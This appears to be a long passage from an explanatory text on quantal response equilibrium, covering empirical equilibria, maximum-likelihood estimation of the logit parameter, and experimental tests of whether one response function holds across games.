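| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Down** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Column always does better with Left. Row earns 2 from Up whatever Column plays, and 2 from Down unless Column plays Right, when it earns less, so Up weakly dominates Down. In a Nash equilibrium, Column always plays Left, so Row may mix Up and Down in any proportion, including always playing Down.

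With unrestricted errors, play can approach all these equilibria, and Velez and Brown prove the same for every game. At a Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses are equally good, so bonuses that shrink to zero are enough to produce the required frequencies.

Payoff monotonicity is more selective. If Column plays Right with any positive probability r, Up's expected payoff is 2r higher than Down's, so Row must play Up at least half the time. Play can therefore approach only equilibria in which the probability of Up is at least 1/2. These are the game's empirical equilibria, Velez and Brown's term for Nash equilibria that are limits of play in which a player chooses one action more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff. Play that settled near any other Nash equilibrium in an experiment would contradict every monotone model of noisy best response. Every finite game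 has at least one empirical equilibrium.

Any probability of Up from 1/2 to 1 is possible here. To approach 3/4 with logit, for example, Row's precision must satisfy 2rλ = ln 3, so that Up is three times as likely as Down. If Column's λ is 4, then r is about 0.0025 and Row's λ must be about 222. As Column becomes more precise, r falls and Row's λ must rise much faster than Column's to keep the probability at 3/4. Both players approach best response, but Row still plays the dominated action a quarter of the time, because it almost never lowers Row's payoff.

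If both players must have the same parameter, each model picks out a single equilibrium.

| As noise vanishes | Limit of the probability of Up |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted errors | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Regular QRE, or logit with a separate λ for each player | anything from 1/2 to 1 |
| Logarithmic cost, same c for both | 0.63 |
| Logit, same λ for both | 0.50 |
| Selten's equilibrium with rare trembles | 1 |

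As in van Damme and Weibull's game, the limits differ because Column's mistakes vanish at different speeds. The limit therefore depends on the functional form, which an experimenter cannot observe directly.

Velez and Brown prove that the empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular QRE whose response functions approach best response. They are also the limits of play in control-cost models whose costs shrink to zero, if the shape of the cost function can change as the costs shrink. In 2019 they left open whether scaling down one fixed cost function per player towards zero could produce every empirical equilibrium.

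Monotone structural QRE cannot always approach every empirical equilibrium if a player has three or more actions. In the game with Low, Middle and High, Column always plays Left in a Nash equilibrium, and Row may play any mix of actions. The empirical equilibria are those in which Row plays High at least as often as Middle and Middle at least as often as Low. Monotone structural QRE can approach only those in which Middle has a probability of at most 1/3, because that limit applies however small the errors are.

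Unlike the older refinements, empirical equilibrium also takes into account how much payoff a player loses by making a mistake. Velez and Brown extend a game of Myerson's, shown here with the opponent's actions along the top and the player's own payoffs in the cells.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **C** | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

Both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium for any c > 0. When play is close to it, A yields about 0 and C about −7, so monotone players choose A more often than C. B is better than A only if c times the opponent's probability of C exceeds the opponent's probability of A, which requires c > 1. So the equilibrium is empirical if and only if c > 1. It is allowed for every c under Selten's theory and for no c under Myerson's, where C becomes infinitely rarer than A. Velez and Brown don't expect laboratory behaviour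 to change abruptly at c = 1, but they find it reasonable that people would stay at B for fear of a large loss and not for fear of a one-cent loss.

Velez and Brown report that data from some auction experiments violate even weak monotonicity. They therefore propose a looser version, in which a player must choose the better of two actions at least m times as often as the worse one, for some m between 0 and 1. In the game with Up and Down, this requires the probability of Up to be at least m/(1 + m). With m = 1/2, the remaining equilibria are those in which Row plays Up at least a third of the time. With m = 0, every Nash equilibrium remains.

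For almost all payoffs, every Nash equilibrium is an empirical equilibrium, so the refinement excludes equilibria only in games with special features, such as exact ties between actions. Velez and Brown reply that the games economists care about are not drawn at random. Auctions, voting rules and school-assignment systems often contain such ties by design. For example, the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder gets exactly the same payoff from many bids.

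## How are the parameters estimated from experimental play?

The logit rule makes numerical predictions only once λ has a value. Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to experimental data this way in 1995, and most later researchers have done the same.

### The likelihood of a set of choices

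Suppose that subjects in the role of player i chose action j on n_ij occasions, and that the model gives the action probability P_ij(λ). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole data set is a product of these probabilities. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

L(λ) = Σ_i Σ_j n_ij ln P_ij(λ).

The log-likelihood L is highest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies, and it falls as they move apart. If the model gives an action probability zero and a subject takes that action, L is minus infinity, so Nash equilibrium often cannot be fitted this way. Each subject usually makes many choices, so the choices are rarely exactly independent, and treating them as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

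The difficulty in a game is that P_ij(λ) depends on how the opponents play. There are two standard ways of dealing with this:

- The equilibrium route solves for the QRE at each λ and picks the λ whose equilibrium has the highest likelihood.
- The observed-payoff route works out what each action earned on average against the opponents' actual frequencies. It holds those payoffs fixed and fits the logit rule to them, as if each player faced an ordinary decision without opponents.

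The observed-payoff method relies on beliefs being correct in a QRE. If subjects are in equilibrium, the observed frequencies of play estimate their beliefs, and the estimates improve as the sample grows. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu used this method in 2005 on auction data, where the many possible valuations and bids make the equilibrium slow to compute.

### Both routes on the same counts

In an invented data set for matching pennies with X = 9, Row plays Up 70 times and Down 30, and Column plays Left 30 times and Right 70. The equilibrium route compares these counts with the logit path.

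| λ | Up | Left | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −138.6 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 37% | −124.5 |
| 1 | 76% | 26% | −123.4 |
| 2 | 68% | 20% | −125.3 |
| 5 | 58% | 17% | −130.2 |
| towards infinity | 50% | 17% | −135.8 |

The likelihood peaks at λ = 1.01. The peak is fairly flat, and any λ from about 0.4 to 2 lies within the usual 95% margin.

For the observed-payoff route, Column's 30% Left means that Up earned Row 2 on average and Down 0.4, a difference of 1.6. Row's 70% Up means that Right earned Column 0.4 and Left −0.4, a difference of 0.8. With F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

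1.6 [0.7 − F(1.6λ)] + 0.8 [0.7 − F(0.8λ)] = 0,

and the solution is λ = 0.64. The fitted frequencies are 74% Up and 37% Left. They are not an equilibrium at that λ, where Row would play Up 78% of the time and Column would play Left 33% of the time.

The estimates differ because, in equilibrium, Up's payoff advantage over Down shrinks as λ rises, from 2.4 at λ = 0.5 to 1.15 at λ = 1. The observed-payoff method keeps the advantage fixed at 1.6, so at λ = 1 it predicts that Row plays Up 83% of the time, which is too often to fit these counts.

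With a separate λ for each player, 0.53 for Row and 1.06 for Column, both routes reproduce the counts exactly, so observed play is an equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, prove for a common λ that the routes agree whenever observed play is an equilibrium. The exact fit has a log-likelihood of −122.2. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between it and the one-parameter fit is 2.5, below the 3.84 needed to reject a common λ at the 5% level.

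That test requires counts, because entering percentages as fractions would leave the estimate of λ unchanged but divide the test statistic by 100. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* refits part of Ochs's data and notes that the log-likelihoods McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1995 are exactly ten times too large. This error would inflate the test statistic by the same factor.

### When the routes disagree

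The equation for λ on the observed-payoff route requires the fitted players to earn the same total expected payoff as the real players did. Bland and Turocy prove this for any game, as long as the estimate is above zero. If the real players earned less than they would have by choosing uniformly at random, the estimate is λ = 0.

This happened with one of Ochs's games, which differs from the running game with X = 7 only in the scale of the payoffs. Bland and Turocy fitted both routes to the four blocks of periods that McKelvey and Palfrey had used. The values of λ are in McKelvey and Palfrey's payoff units, so they are not comparable with those above.

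| Periods | Observed Up | Observed Left | λ, equilibrium route | λ, observed-payoff route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinity | 0 |

In the last block, play was close to the Nash mixture of 50% Up and 20% Left, and the equilibrium route estimates it to be exactly that mixture. Up was slightly better than Down, but Row chose it less than half the time. Left was slightly better than Right, but Column chose it little more than a quarter of the time. Because both players mostly took the worse action, the observed-payoff route instead gives the estimate that they ignored payoffs altogether. It gives the same estimate for any data on that side of the Nash mixture, however close they are to it.

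The observed-payoff route can also fail near a mixed equilibrium when both players favour the better action. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Row plays Up 52% of the time and Column plays Left 18% of the time at X = 9. The equilibrium route gives a λ of about 19 and fits both frequencies within about a percentage point. The observed-payoff route gives a λ of 3.7 and predicts that Column plays Left 43% of the time. Payoff differences are tiny near the Nash mixture, so no common λ applied to them can make Column avoid Left so strongly. In the equilibrium, Column avoids Left because Row would otherwise play Up far more often.

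Bland and Turocy also tested the routes on simulated auctions, drawing 200 samples from the logit equilibrium for each true value of λ. Two bidders with private valuations bid for one object, and valuations were slightly lower in one version of the auction than in the other. With a true λ of 16, the median estimate on the equilibrium route was 16.1 with low valuations and 16.2 with high ones. On the observed-payoff route it was 12.9 and 15.0. A researcher who used the observed-payoff route might conclude that bidders are less precise when valuations are low, although the simulated bidders were equally precise in both versions. The direction of the error depends on the game, and Bland and Turocy construct some games in which this route overestimates players' precision.

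They advise solving for the equilibrium and argue that, in two-player games, computing time rarely justifies the shortcut. Their program follows the path of equilibria by stepping along its tangent and then correcting back onto the curve. It takes about 20 minutes for a two-bidder auction with 50 valuations and 100 bids. Gambit still offers both methods, with a warning that the shortcut's estimates deviate systematically in most cases. In *Application*, an online chapter, Bland says that the shortcut he used in a 2019 paper can be unreliable.

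### Several equilibria and extreme values

The equilibrium route has a problem of its own when a game has more than one equilibrium at the same λ. Consider a coordination game in which two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both play A with probability x, the logit condition is

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(3x − 1).

At λ = 4 it has three solutions, in which A is played 2.4%, 23.5% or more than 99.9% of the time. On the path that starts at λ = 0, which McKelvey and Palfrey call the principal branch, x rises from one half towards 1. The other two solutions lie on a separate branch that exists only for λ above about 3.1.

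Suppose a group has settled on B and plays A only 10% of the time. On the principal branch the best fit is λ = 0, with A at 50%. The other branch fits the data exactly at λ = 3.14. Gambit's estimation routine searches only the principal branch, so users have to check for others themselves. The observed-payoff route also gives λ = ln 9/0.7 = 3.14, since A earned 0.7 less than B. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, proposes a simulation method that can estimate QRE when several equilibria exist.

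The likelihood can have more than one local peak even along a single branch, as in matching pennies. At X = 9, with Up played 48% of the time and Left 20%, the likelihood falls as λ first rises from 0, because the predicted probability of Up increases. It then rises again and is highest as λ goes to infinity. A search that stopped at the first peak would give λ = 0, which is random play.

Estimates of zero and infinity are common enough that Bland and Turocy report medians, since one infinite estimate makes an average useless. Software may report an infinite estimate as a large number, as when *Doing statistical game theory* gets a λ of about a million for Ochs's last block. Large finite estimates are almost as imprecise. At X = 9, raising λ from 20 to 100 lowers the predicted probability of Up from 52% to 50.4%, a difference no ordinary experiment could detect. In ordinary matching pennies,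 where X = 1, λ cannot be estimated at all, because at every λ the model predicts that both players choose each action half the time.

### Control costs and the power rule

The same two routes work for the logarithmic control cost, with c in place of λ and the cost's first-order condition in place of the logit rule. For the invented counts of 70 Up and 30 Left, the equilibrium route gives c of about 0.52 and the observed-payoff route gives 0.65. The log-likelihood on the equilibrium route is −123.2, compared with −123.4 for logit, a difference too small to favor either model.

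Velez and Brown designed their spline cost partly for estimation. In a single game, however, it has as many free slope differences as a player has independent frequencies, so the fit leaves no degrees of freedom to test the shape of the cost.

With the power rule, the estimate depends heavily on the constant the researcher adds to make all payoffs positive. For the invented counts, the observed-payoff route gives an exponent r of 1.8 when 2 is added to every payoff and 7.1 when 10 is added. If the researcher chooses the constant to improve the fit, it counts as a second parameter.

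### Pooling different people

Experimenters usually estimate a single λ from the choices of a whole group, although its members may differ in precision. Golman (2011) points out in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* that averaging the choice probabilities of logit players with different λ does not produce a logit choice rule.

Suppose that half of a group has λ = 1 and half has λ = 3, and that actions 1 and 2 pay 1 and 0. With only these two actions, the group chooses action 1 about 5.3 times as often as action 2. Adding a third action that pays 2 lowers the ratio to 3.2, though it would not change the ratio for a single logit player. The group's ratio falls because nearly all the members with λ = 3 move to the third action, so most of those still choosing between the first two have λ = 1.

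With only two actions, a single λ can always match the group's average choice at any one payoff difference d. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, gives the formula for m people with precisions λ₁, …, λ_m:

λ = (1/d) F⁻¹( (1/m) Σ F(λ_i d) ).

For the group with precisions 1 and 3, it gives these values.

| Payoff difference | Fitted λ |
|---|---|
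| 0.1 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.07 |

The fitted λ is below the group's average of 2, and it falls towards the precision of the least precise members as the stakes rise. When the stakes are high, the more precise members make almost no mistakes, so nearly all the mistakes come from the others. Golman proves that this downward bias occurs for any error distribution with a single peak, not just the logit one. There is no formula for games with more than two actions, but the fitted λ was below the average in 93% of about 8,000 simulations.

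The table also shows that the estimate changes with the stakes even when nobody's precision does. Golman takes an extreme case from an experiment by Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport, in which 90% of subjects chose an action that always paid 1 more than the alternative. A single λ of ln 9, or 2.2, fits this result. A group in which half the people have λ = 1.39 and half have λ = 461 would also choose the action 90% of the time. If this mixed group played for a hundredth of the payoffs, the fitted λ would be 108. Golman concludes that the estimate from one game can't be used to make precise predictions about another, although responsiveness still implies that people would choose the worse action at least 10% of the time in the smaller game. A researcher can instead estimate a spread of precisions across people, but this requires more parameters.

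### Counting parameters

A good fit is less impressive the more numbers the researcher was free to choose. The table gives this count for five matching pennies games, where the experiment yields ten frequencies, one per player per game.

| Model | Refitted in every game | Same values in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, one λ for both players | 5 | 1 |
| Logit, one λ per player | 10 | 2 |
| Logarithmic cost, one c for both players | 5 | 1 |
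| Power rule, r and an added constant | 10 | 2 |
| Spline cost, one function per player | 10 | 10 |

With a λ for each player in each game, logit has as many parameters as there are frequencies, so a perfect fit shows only that play was payoff monotone. If each player chose the better action more often whenever more was at stake, the spline can fit perfectly even with the same cost function for a player in every game. Velez and Brown observe that studies reporting a good fit usually include no formal test, even of monotonicity. Such a test needs a lot of data, because the payoff ranking of a player's actions depends on the frequencies of all the opponents' actions.

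A model with one λ per game is stricter, but in a small experiment it can still fit about as well as another model that makes very different predictions elsewhere. Logit with λ = 1.01 and the logarithmic control cost with c = 0.52 fit the invented counts almost equally well. But if the better of two actions paid 10 more than the other, the logit player would choose the worse one about once in 24,000 choices, and the control-cost player about once in 20.

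## Can one parameter value serve for several games?

A value of λ or c estimated in one game helps predict play in another only if the players' response function stays the same when the payoffs change. If it does stay the same, the models have different implications.

### What a fixed parameter predicts

Under logit and control costs, choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences. With a fixed λ or cost function c, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, while doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ or halving c. Under the power rule, choice probabilities depend on payoff ratios, so doubling every payoff changes nothing, but adding a positive constant makes choice noisier.

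The table gives equilibria of matching pennies at X = 9. Each cell shows the frequency of Up, then of Left. Luce's rule needs positive payoffs, so its column starts from a game with 2 added to every payoff.

| Change to the game | Logit, λ = 1 | Logarithmic cost, c = 1 | Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76%, 26% | 75%, 38% | 70%, 40% |
| Add 8 to every payoff | 76%, 26% | 75%, 38% | 58%, 49% |
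| Double every payoff | 68%, 20% | 76%, 29% | 70%, 40% |
| Give Row a second copy of Up | 81%, 23% | 79%, 36% | 80%, 35% |

For logit, doubling the payoffs gives the λ = 2 equilibrium, in which Up is rarer because Column avoids Left more strongly.

In the last row, Up is duplicated as in the red-bus/blue-bus problem, and both copies are counted together. Under logit, listing an action m times has the same effect as raising its payoff by (ln m)/λ. With λ = 1, a second copy of Up is equivalent to adding 0.69 to its payoff. An experimenter who lists an action twice can change the estimate of λ without changing anything that matters to the players. If Column's frequency of Left stayed at 26%, a researcher who counted the two copies as one action would estimate Row's λ at 1.60.

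Bland and Turocy prove that, within one game, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the set of logit equilibria. It changes only the λ attached to each equilibrium. They describe λ as measured in units of inverse utility, so its value depends on the currency.

When the two players' points are worth different amounts, the hypothesis that both are equally precise means something different in points than in money. In Ochs's matching pennies experiment, a point was worth four times as much to Column as to Row. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the points to money before fitting a common λ. In their fitted equilibrium for the first 16 periods, Row plays Up 62% of the time and Column plays Left 38% of the time. If Row had Column's λ per point instead of per unit of money, these figures would be 72% and 29%.

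### Published values of λ

In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE to several experiments, expressing all payoffs in 1982 US cents to make the estimates comparable. *Doing statistical game theory* gives their conversion factors and some of their estimates. The table adds the largest difference between two payoffs in each game, and the probability that a player with the estimated λ takes the better of two actions whose payoffs differ by one cent. The win-or-lose games by Barry O'Neill and by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel have four and five actions per player, respectively.

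| Experiment | λ per 1982 cent | Better action chosen at a one-cent difference | Largest payoff difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, periods 1–16 | 1.86 | 86% | 1.1 cents |
| Ochs, periods 17–32 | 1.57 | 83% | 1.1 cents |
| Ochs, periods 33–48 | 3.31 | 96% | 1.1 cents |
| O'Neill | about 1.3 | 79% | 9.1 cents |
| Rapoport and Boebel | about 0.25 | 56% | 11.4 cents |

The highest λ is about 13 times the lowest, even without Ochs's last four periods, for which the estimate is infinite. Some of this variation may be chance. *Doing statistical game theory* simulated 50 plays of Ochs's game a hundred times with a true λ of 1.5. The estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, with the middle half between 1.05 and 1.88. Ochs's first two estimates fall inside that middle half, so they are no evidence of a change in precision. The later rise to 3.31 and then to infinity looks more like learning. A λ that depends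 on experience can't be applied to a new game without some assumption about how experienced the players are.

In these three experiments λ is lower where the stakes are higher, which would make sense if errors grow with payoffs. But multiplying λ by the largest payoff difference does not give a constant either. The product is between 1.7 and 3.7 for Ochs's three blocks, about 12 for O'Neill and about 3 for Rapoport and Boebel. The experiments also differ in subjects and in the number of actions, so one can't attribute the differences in λ to the stakes alone.

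McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested the effect of scale more directly in 2000 by varying the payoff magnitudes in asymmetric matching pennies. For a group with λ = 0.5 in the game with X = 9, logit predicts that quadrupling all payoffs lowers Up from 77% to 68% and Left from 37% to 20%. The experimental data gave little support to logit's predictions about payoff magnitude. The model fitted significantly better when it allowed subjects to differ in precision. Golman showed that a single λ fitted to such a mixed group falls as stakes rise even if each member's λ is constant, so a failure of the scale prediction for a group is weaker evidence against logit than it seems.

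The stakes in those games were small. Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported a lottery experiment in 2002 in which they multiplied payoffs of a few dollars by 20, 50 and 90. Logit with a fixed λ fits such a range poorly. If people choose the better of two options 60% of the time at the lowest stakes, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the payoffs by 90 raises those odds to the 90th power, so logit predicts fewer than one mistake in a quadrillion choices. The power rule still predicts mistakes 40% of the time. Holt and Laury used the power rule with a utility function that let risk aversion vary with the stakes, and one noise parameter served for all the payoff scales. Goeree and colleagues' 2005 claim that the power rule does better over a wide range of stakes rests on evidence of this kind, which comes from individual choices rather than games.

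### A test that needs no formula

A λ that varies across games could mean that the logit formula is wrong, or that no fixed response function fits. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs a prediction that holds for every error distribution or cost function.

Both families provide one. With control costs, a player's choice probabilities maximise expected payoff minus a cost V(p). With additive errors they do too, for the function V that Hofbauer and Sandholm derived. Suppose that V is the same in two games, and that the player faces expected payoffs π and plays p in one game, and faces π′ and plays p′ in the other. In the first game p must do at least as well as p′, and in the second p′ must do at least as well as p:

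Σ_j π_j p_j − V(p) ≥ Σ_j π_j p′_j − V(p′),

Σ_j π′_j p′_j − V(p′) ≥ Σ_j π′_j p_j − V(p).

Adding the two inequalities removes V:

Σ_j π_j p_j + Σ_j π′_j p′_j ≥ Σ_j π_j p′_j + Σ_j π′_j p_j.

The left side is what the player earns in the two games. The right side is what the player would earn by swapping the two sets of frequencies, with the opponents' play unchanged. The swap can't raise total earnings, because it leaves the total cost the same and the player was already maximizing earnings minus cost in each game.

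The argument works for any number of games. Moving each game's choice frequencies to the next game, and the last game's to the first, cannot raise total expected payoff. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. For two actions, comparing pairs of games is enough, and the condition requires only that a player never choose an action less often when its advantage over the other is larger.

With three or more actions, cycles of three or more games can rule out behaviour that exchanges between two games do not. Suppose a player meets three games, each with actions 1, 2 and 3. Action 1 pays 1 in the first game, action 2 in the second and action 3 in the third, and the other two actions pay nothing. In each game the player chooses the paying action 40% of the time, the next one in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 another 45%, and the remaining one 15%. Exchanging frequencies between any two of the games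 lowers the player's total payoff in those games from 0.80 to 0.60. But if each game receives the frequencies from the game before it, with the first receiving those from the third, the total over all three rises from 1.20 to 1.35, so no fixed control-cost function or error distribution can produce these frequencies.

A regular response function need not satisfy the condition. Luce's rule is regular on positive payoffs, but it gives the better action a probability of 67% when the payoffs are 1 and 2 and only 50.5% when they are 101 and 103, so the probability falls even though the payoff advantage doubles. Behavior can also satisfy the condition without being regular. Someone who chooses action 1 in 90% of plays of every game, regardless of payoffs, satisfies it because exchanging identical frequencies changes nothing. This behavior violates responsiveness, and also monotonicity in any game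 where action 1 is the worse one.

Haile and colleagues had proposed a related test for two games. The test ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the other. For any k, the total probability of the top k actions should not fall. Models with fixed additive errors satisfy this condition because an action outside the top k gained less than every action inside it, so it can't replace one of them as the player's choice. Models with separable control costs satisfy it too. Each probability depends on the action's payoff minus the common number μ, so actions whose payoffs rose more than μ become more likely and the others become less likely.

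With three actions, the exchange inequality does not imply this ranking condition, although *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* states that it does for two games. Suppose the payoffs rise by 10, 1 and 0 from one game to the other, and the frequencies change by +20, −30 and +10 percentage points. Exchanging the frequencies would lower the total payoff by 1.7, so cyclic monotonicity holds. But the two actions whose payoffs rose most have together lost 10 percentage points, which neither additive errors nor separable costs allow. Data can therefore satisfy cyclic monotonicity even when both models are wrong.

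### The card-game experiment

Emerson Melo, Kirill Pogorelskiy and Matthew Shum turned cyclic monotonicity into a statistical test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* and ran an experiment with 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each player chooses 1, 2 or Joker. Row wins if the players choose different numbers or both choose Joker, and Column wins otherwise. In the basic game the winner gets 30 points and the loser 10. The other three games change only what Row earns:

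- Game 2 pays Row 55 instead of 30 when both choose Joker.
- Game 3 pays Row 25 instead of 10 when both choose 1 or both choose 2.
- Game 4 pays Row 20 instead of 10 when both choose 1.

Column's payoffs are the same in all four games, so in the Nash equilibrium Row always plays each card a third of the time. Each subject played 40 rounds, across either two or all four games, against opponents who changed at random. The four games form 20 distinct cycles, which gives 40 inequalities for the two roles. The test statistic is the sum of the squared violations, each scaled by its standard error.

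The test on the pooled data clearly rejected the hypothesis, with a statistic of 68.2 against a 5% critical value of 30.0. Only Row's average play violated any of the inequalities. Games 3 and 4 illustrate the violations. The table uses the published average frequencies to calculate what each card earned Row.

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3, points earned | 20.3 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
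| Game 3, frequency | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Game 4, points earned | 17.8 | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| Game 4, frequency | 47% | 22% | 31% |

In Game 4, Row players chose card 1 most often, although card 2 earned almost two points more. They earned 37.9 points on average from one round of each game. If the two sets of frequencies had been exchanged, they would have earned 38.3.

The three economists then tested each subject separately, to allow error distributions to differ between people. They used a subject's own choices in the opposite role as that subject's belief about opponents. At the 5% level, they could not reject the hypothesis for 67 of the 96 subjects. When they used the opponents' actual play instead, they rejected it for 7 subjects as Row and 16 as Column.

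These results support fixed response functions less than they seem to. The average subject's frequencies violated 42% of the inequalities, but with only 40 choices per subject, most violations were measured too imprecisely to be statistically significant. For the test to reject in every simulation with 1,000 choices, more than about 60% of the play had to come from a pattern that broke all the inequalities.

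Differences between people also cannot fully explain the pooled rejection. Because the inequalities are linear in the choice probabilities, a group's average satisfies them if every member does while facing the same expected payoffs. But this holds only if the same people play all the games, and only one of the three sessions played Game 4.

The test also assumes risk neutrality and a single equilibrium in each game. Allowing for risk aversion did not change the results, but risk aversion matters little in these games because the payoffs are similar.

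### When utility and errors are both unknown

A rejection could still come from a wrong assumption about how people value money. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) avoid this problem by estimating both the utility function and the error distribution from the data, without assuming a formula for either. They still assume invariance, meaning that a player's error distribution is the same in every game.

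Their method relies on the fact that, when a player's own payoffs are fixed, the difference in expected utility between the player's two actions is linear in the opponent's choice probability. Changing the opponent's payoffs changes that probability and therefore the difference in expected utility, so the player's choice frequencies trace out part of the error distribution. Repeating this with different own payoffs traces out another part. The two parts must agree where they overlap, and the authors test whether they do. In an appendix, they relax invariance and let the errors depend on the player's own payoffs, but not on the opponent's.

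In the experiment, 100 participants in Vienna played 200 matching pennies games each. One of each player's payoffs varied from €10 to €48 in steps of €2, and the other payoffs stayed at €8 or €16. Players kept the same role throughout and faced changing opponents. Their earnings came from one game drawn at random, so a euro in any one game was worth half a cent on average.

Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected QRE for the population as a whole under every specification. The 5% critical value for the test statistic is 12.6.

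| Utility | Errors | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to money | Logit | 245.7 |
| Unknown | Logit | 181.5 |
| Equal to money | Unknown | 94.7 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 93.8 |

Dropping the logit formula helped much more than dropping the assumption about utility, and without the formula, a flexible utility function made almost no difference. With two actions per player, an unrestricted error distribution also covers fixed control costs, so the rejection applies to them too, but not to regular QRE, which lets the response function depend on the level of the payoffs.

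With 10,000 choices per role, a test can detect departures that are too small to matter for most purposes. The authors therefore also measured fit on a scale from 0, for predicting every choice with a coin toss, to 100%, for a flexible curve fitted directly to the choice frequencies. With unknown errors, QRE scored above 90%. It also did best when they estimated the model on half of the participants and predicted the other half. Both halves played games of the same kind, so this tests whether the estimates carry over to other people, not to other kinds of games.

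Assuming that utility equals money and errors are logit, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected quantal response for 70% of individual participants. Relaxing either assumption lowered this to about 50%, and relaxing both lowered it to 30%. In their simulations with 200 choices per player, the test at the 5% level wrongly rejected quantal response for 8% to 13% of the players who followed it. The 30% rejection rate is therefore higher than chance would produce, but most participants behaved as a fixed response function predicts.

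The simulations also show that an analyst who assumes the wrong formula can reject QRE even when players follow it. When the simulated players' errors were asymmetric and the analyst assumed logit, 2,000 choices were enough to reject QRE every time.

Very small and very large estimated errors were more common than under logit, and medium ones were rarer. A mixture of precise and imprecise people would produce this pattern, and so would a control cost like the logarithmic one, under which large mistakes remain fairly common. The errors also did not average zero, as participants chose the action at the top of the screen as if it paid about €3 more than it did. When two actions are nearly equal in value, such players will often choose the slightly worse one because it is at the top, so their play is not payoff monotone. Randomising the order of the actions would remove the bias from the averages,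 but not from any one screen.

The study also offers a rare comparison of λ across experiments. Hoelzemann and colleagues rescaled utility so that the lowest possible payoff counts as 0 and the highest as 1. The spread of the errors then corresponds to a logit λ of about 7.5. Under the same rescaling, an earlier estimate by Goeree and colleagues from a different matching pennies game was 6.67. The two values are close, but the rescaling assumes that noise is proportional to the range of payoffs in the experiment, which is closer to the power rule than to a fixed λ per euro.

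### Adding a parameter that may travel better

If λ changes from game to game, it may be absorbing something the model leaves out. Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion to QRE in their 2002 reanalysis of matching pennies experiments. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to estimates from auctions and individual lottery choices, so the parameter is probably measuring something real.

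Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argue that risk aversion does not solve the problem in general. They add a bonus δ for actions that stand out, which they call focal. A logit player in their model chooses according to λ times the expected payoff, plus δ if the action is focal. They apply it to two matching pennies games from a 2001 paper by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. In both games a player earns 80 cents for winning and 40 cents for losing, except that Row earns $3.20 for Up against Left in one game and 44 cents in the other.

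Fitting these games with logit requires very different values of λ. Measured per ten cents, the values that fit Row's frequencies are 2.84 in the $3.20 game and 5.09 in the 44-cent game, while those that fit Column's are 0.45 and 0.41. The focal model adds a bonus for the focal action, which it takes to be Up in the $3.20 game and Down in the 44-cent game. Both players' frequencies can then be fitted with a λ of 0.45 and a bonus of 59 cents in the first game, and a λ of 0.41 and a bonus of 54 cents in the second.

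The stable λ is weak evidence that one value serves for both games, because the model fits each game's two frequencies with two parameters. The bonus δ applies only to Row, so it makes up any difference between Row's play and what λ alone predicts, and λ is the value that plain logit already gives for Column. A better test uses the same λ and δ for both games, which leaves two parameters to fit four frequencies.

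| | Up, $3.20 game | Left, $3.20 game | Up, 44-cent game | Left, 44-cent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |
| Logit, λ = 0.63 | 79% | 19% | 35% | 68% |
| Focal logit, λ = 0.42, δ = 55 cents | 95% | 18% | 8% | 81% |

The focal model fits to within two percentage points everywhere. The Akaike criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter, falls from 89.3 for logit to 73.4 for the focal model. Allowing a different bonus in each game raises it to 75.4, so the data give no reason to let the bonus vary. The evidence is limited because each game had only 25 players in each role, so two people make up 8% of a role.

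The model also needs a rule for identifying focal actions without using the data. Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose one based on regret, the most a player could have gained by choosing differently. An action is focal if its regret is no higher than the average over the player's actions. In the $3.20 game, Up has a regret of 40 cents and Down one of $2.80, so Up is focal. In the 44-cent game, Up's regret is still 40 cents but Down's is only 4, so Down is focal. Column's two actions have equal regrets, so both are focal and the bonus cancels out.

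In the running game, the rule makes both of Row's actions focal at X = 1 but only Up focal at any X above 1. If the bonus δ is the same in every game, Row's predicted frequency of Up therefore jumps as soon as X exceeds 1. Letting the bonus grow with X would avoid the jump, but the bonus would then be a new free parameter in each game and would no longer help to predict behaviour.

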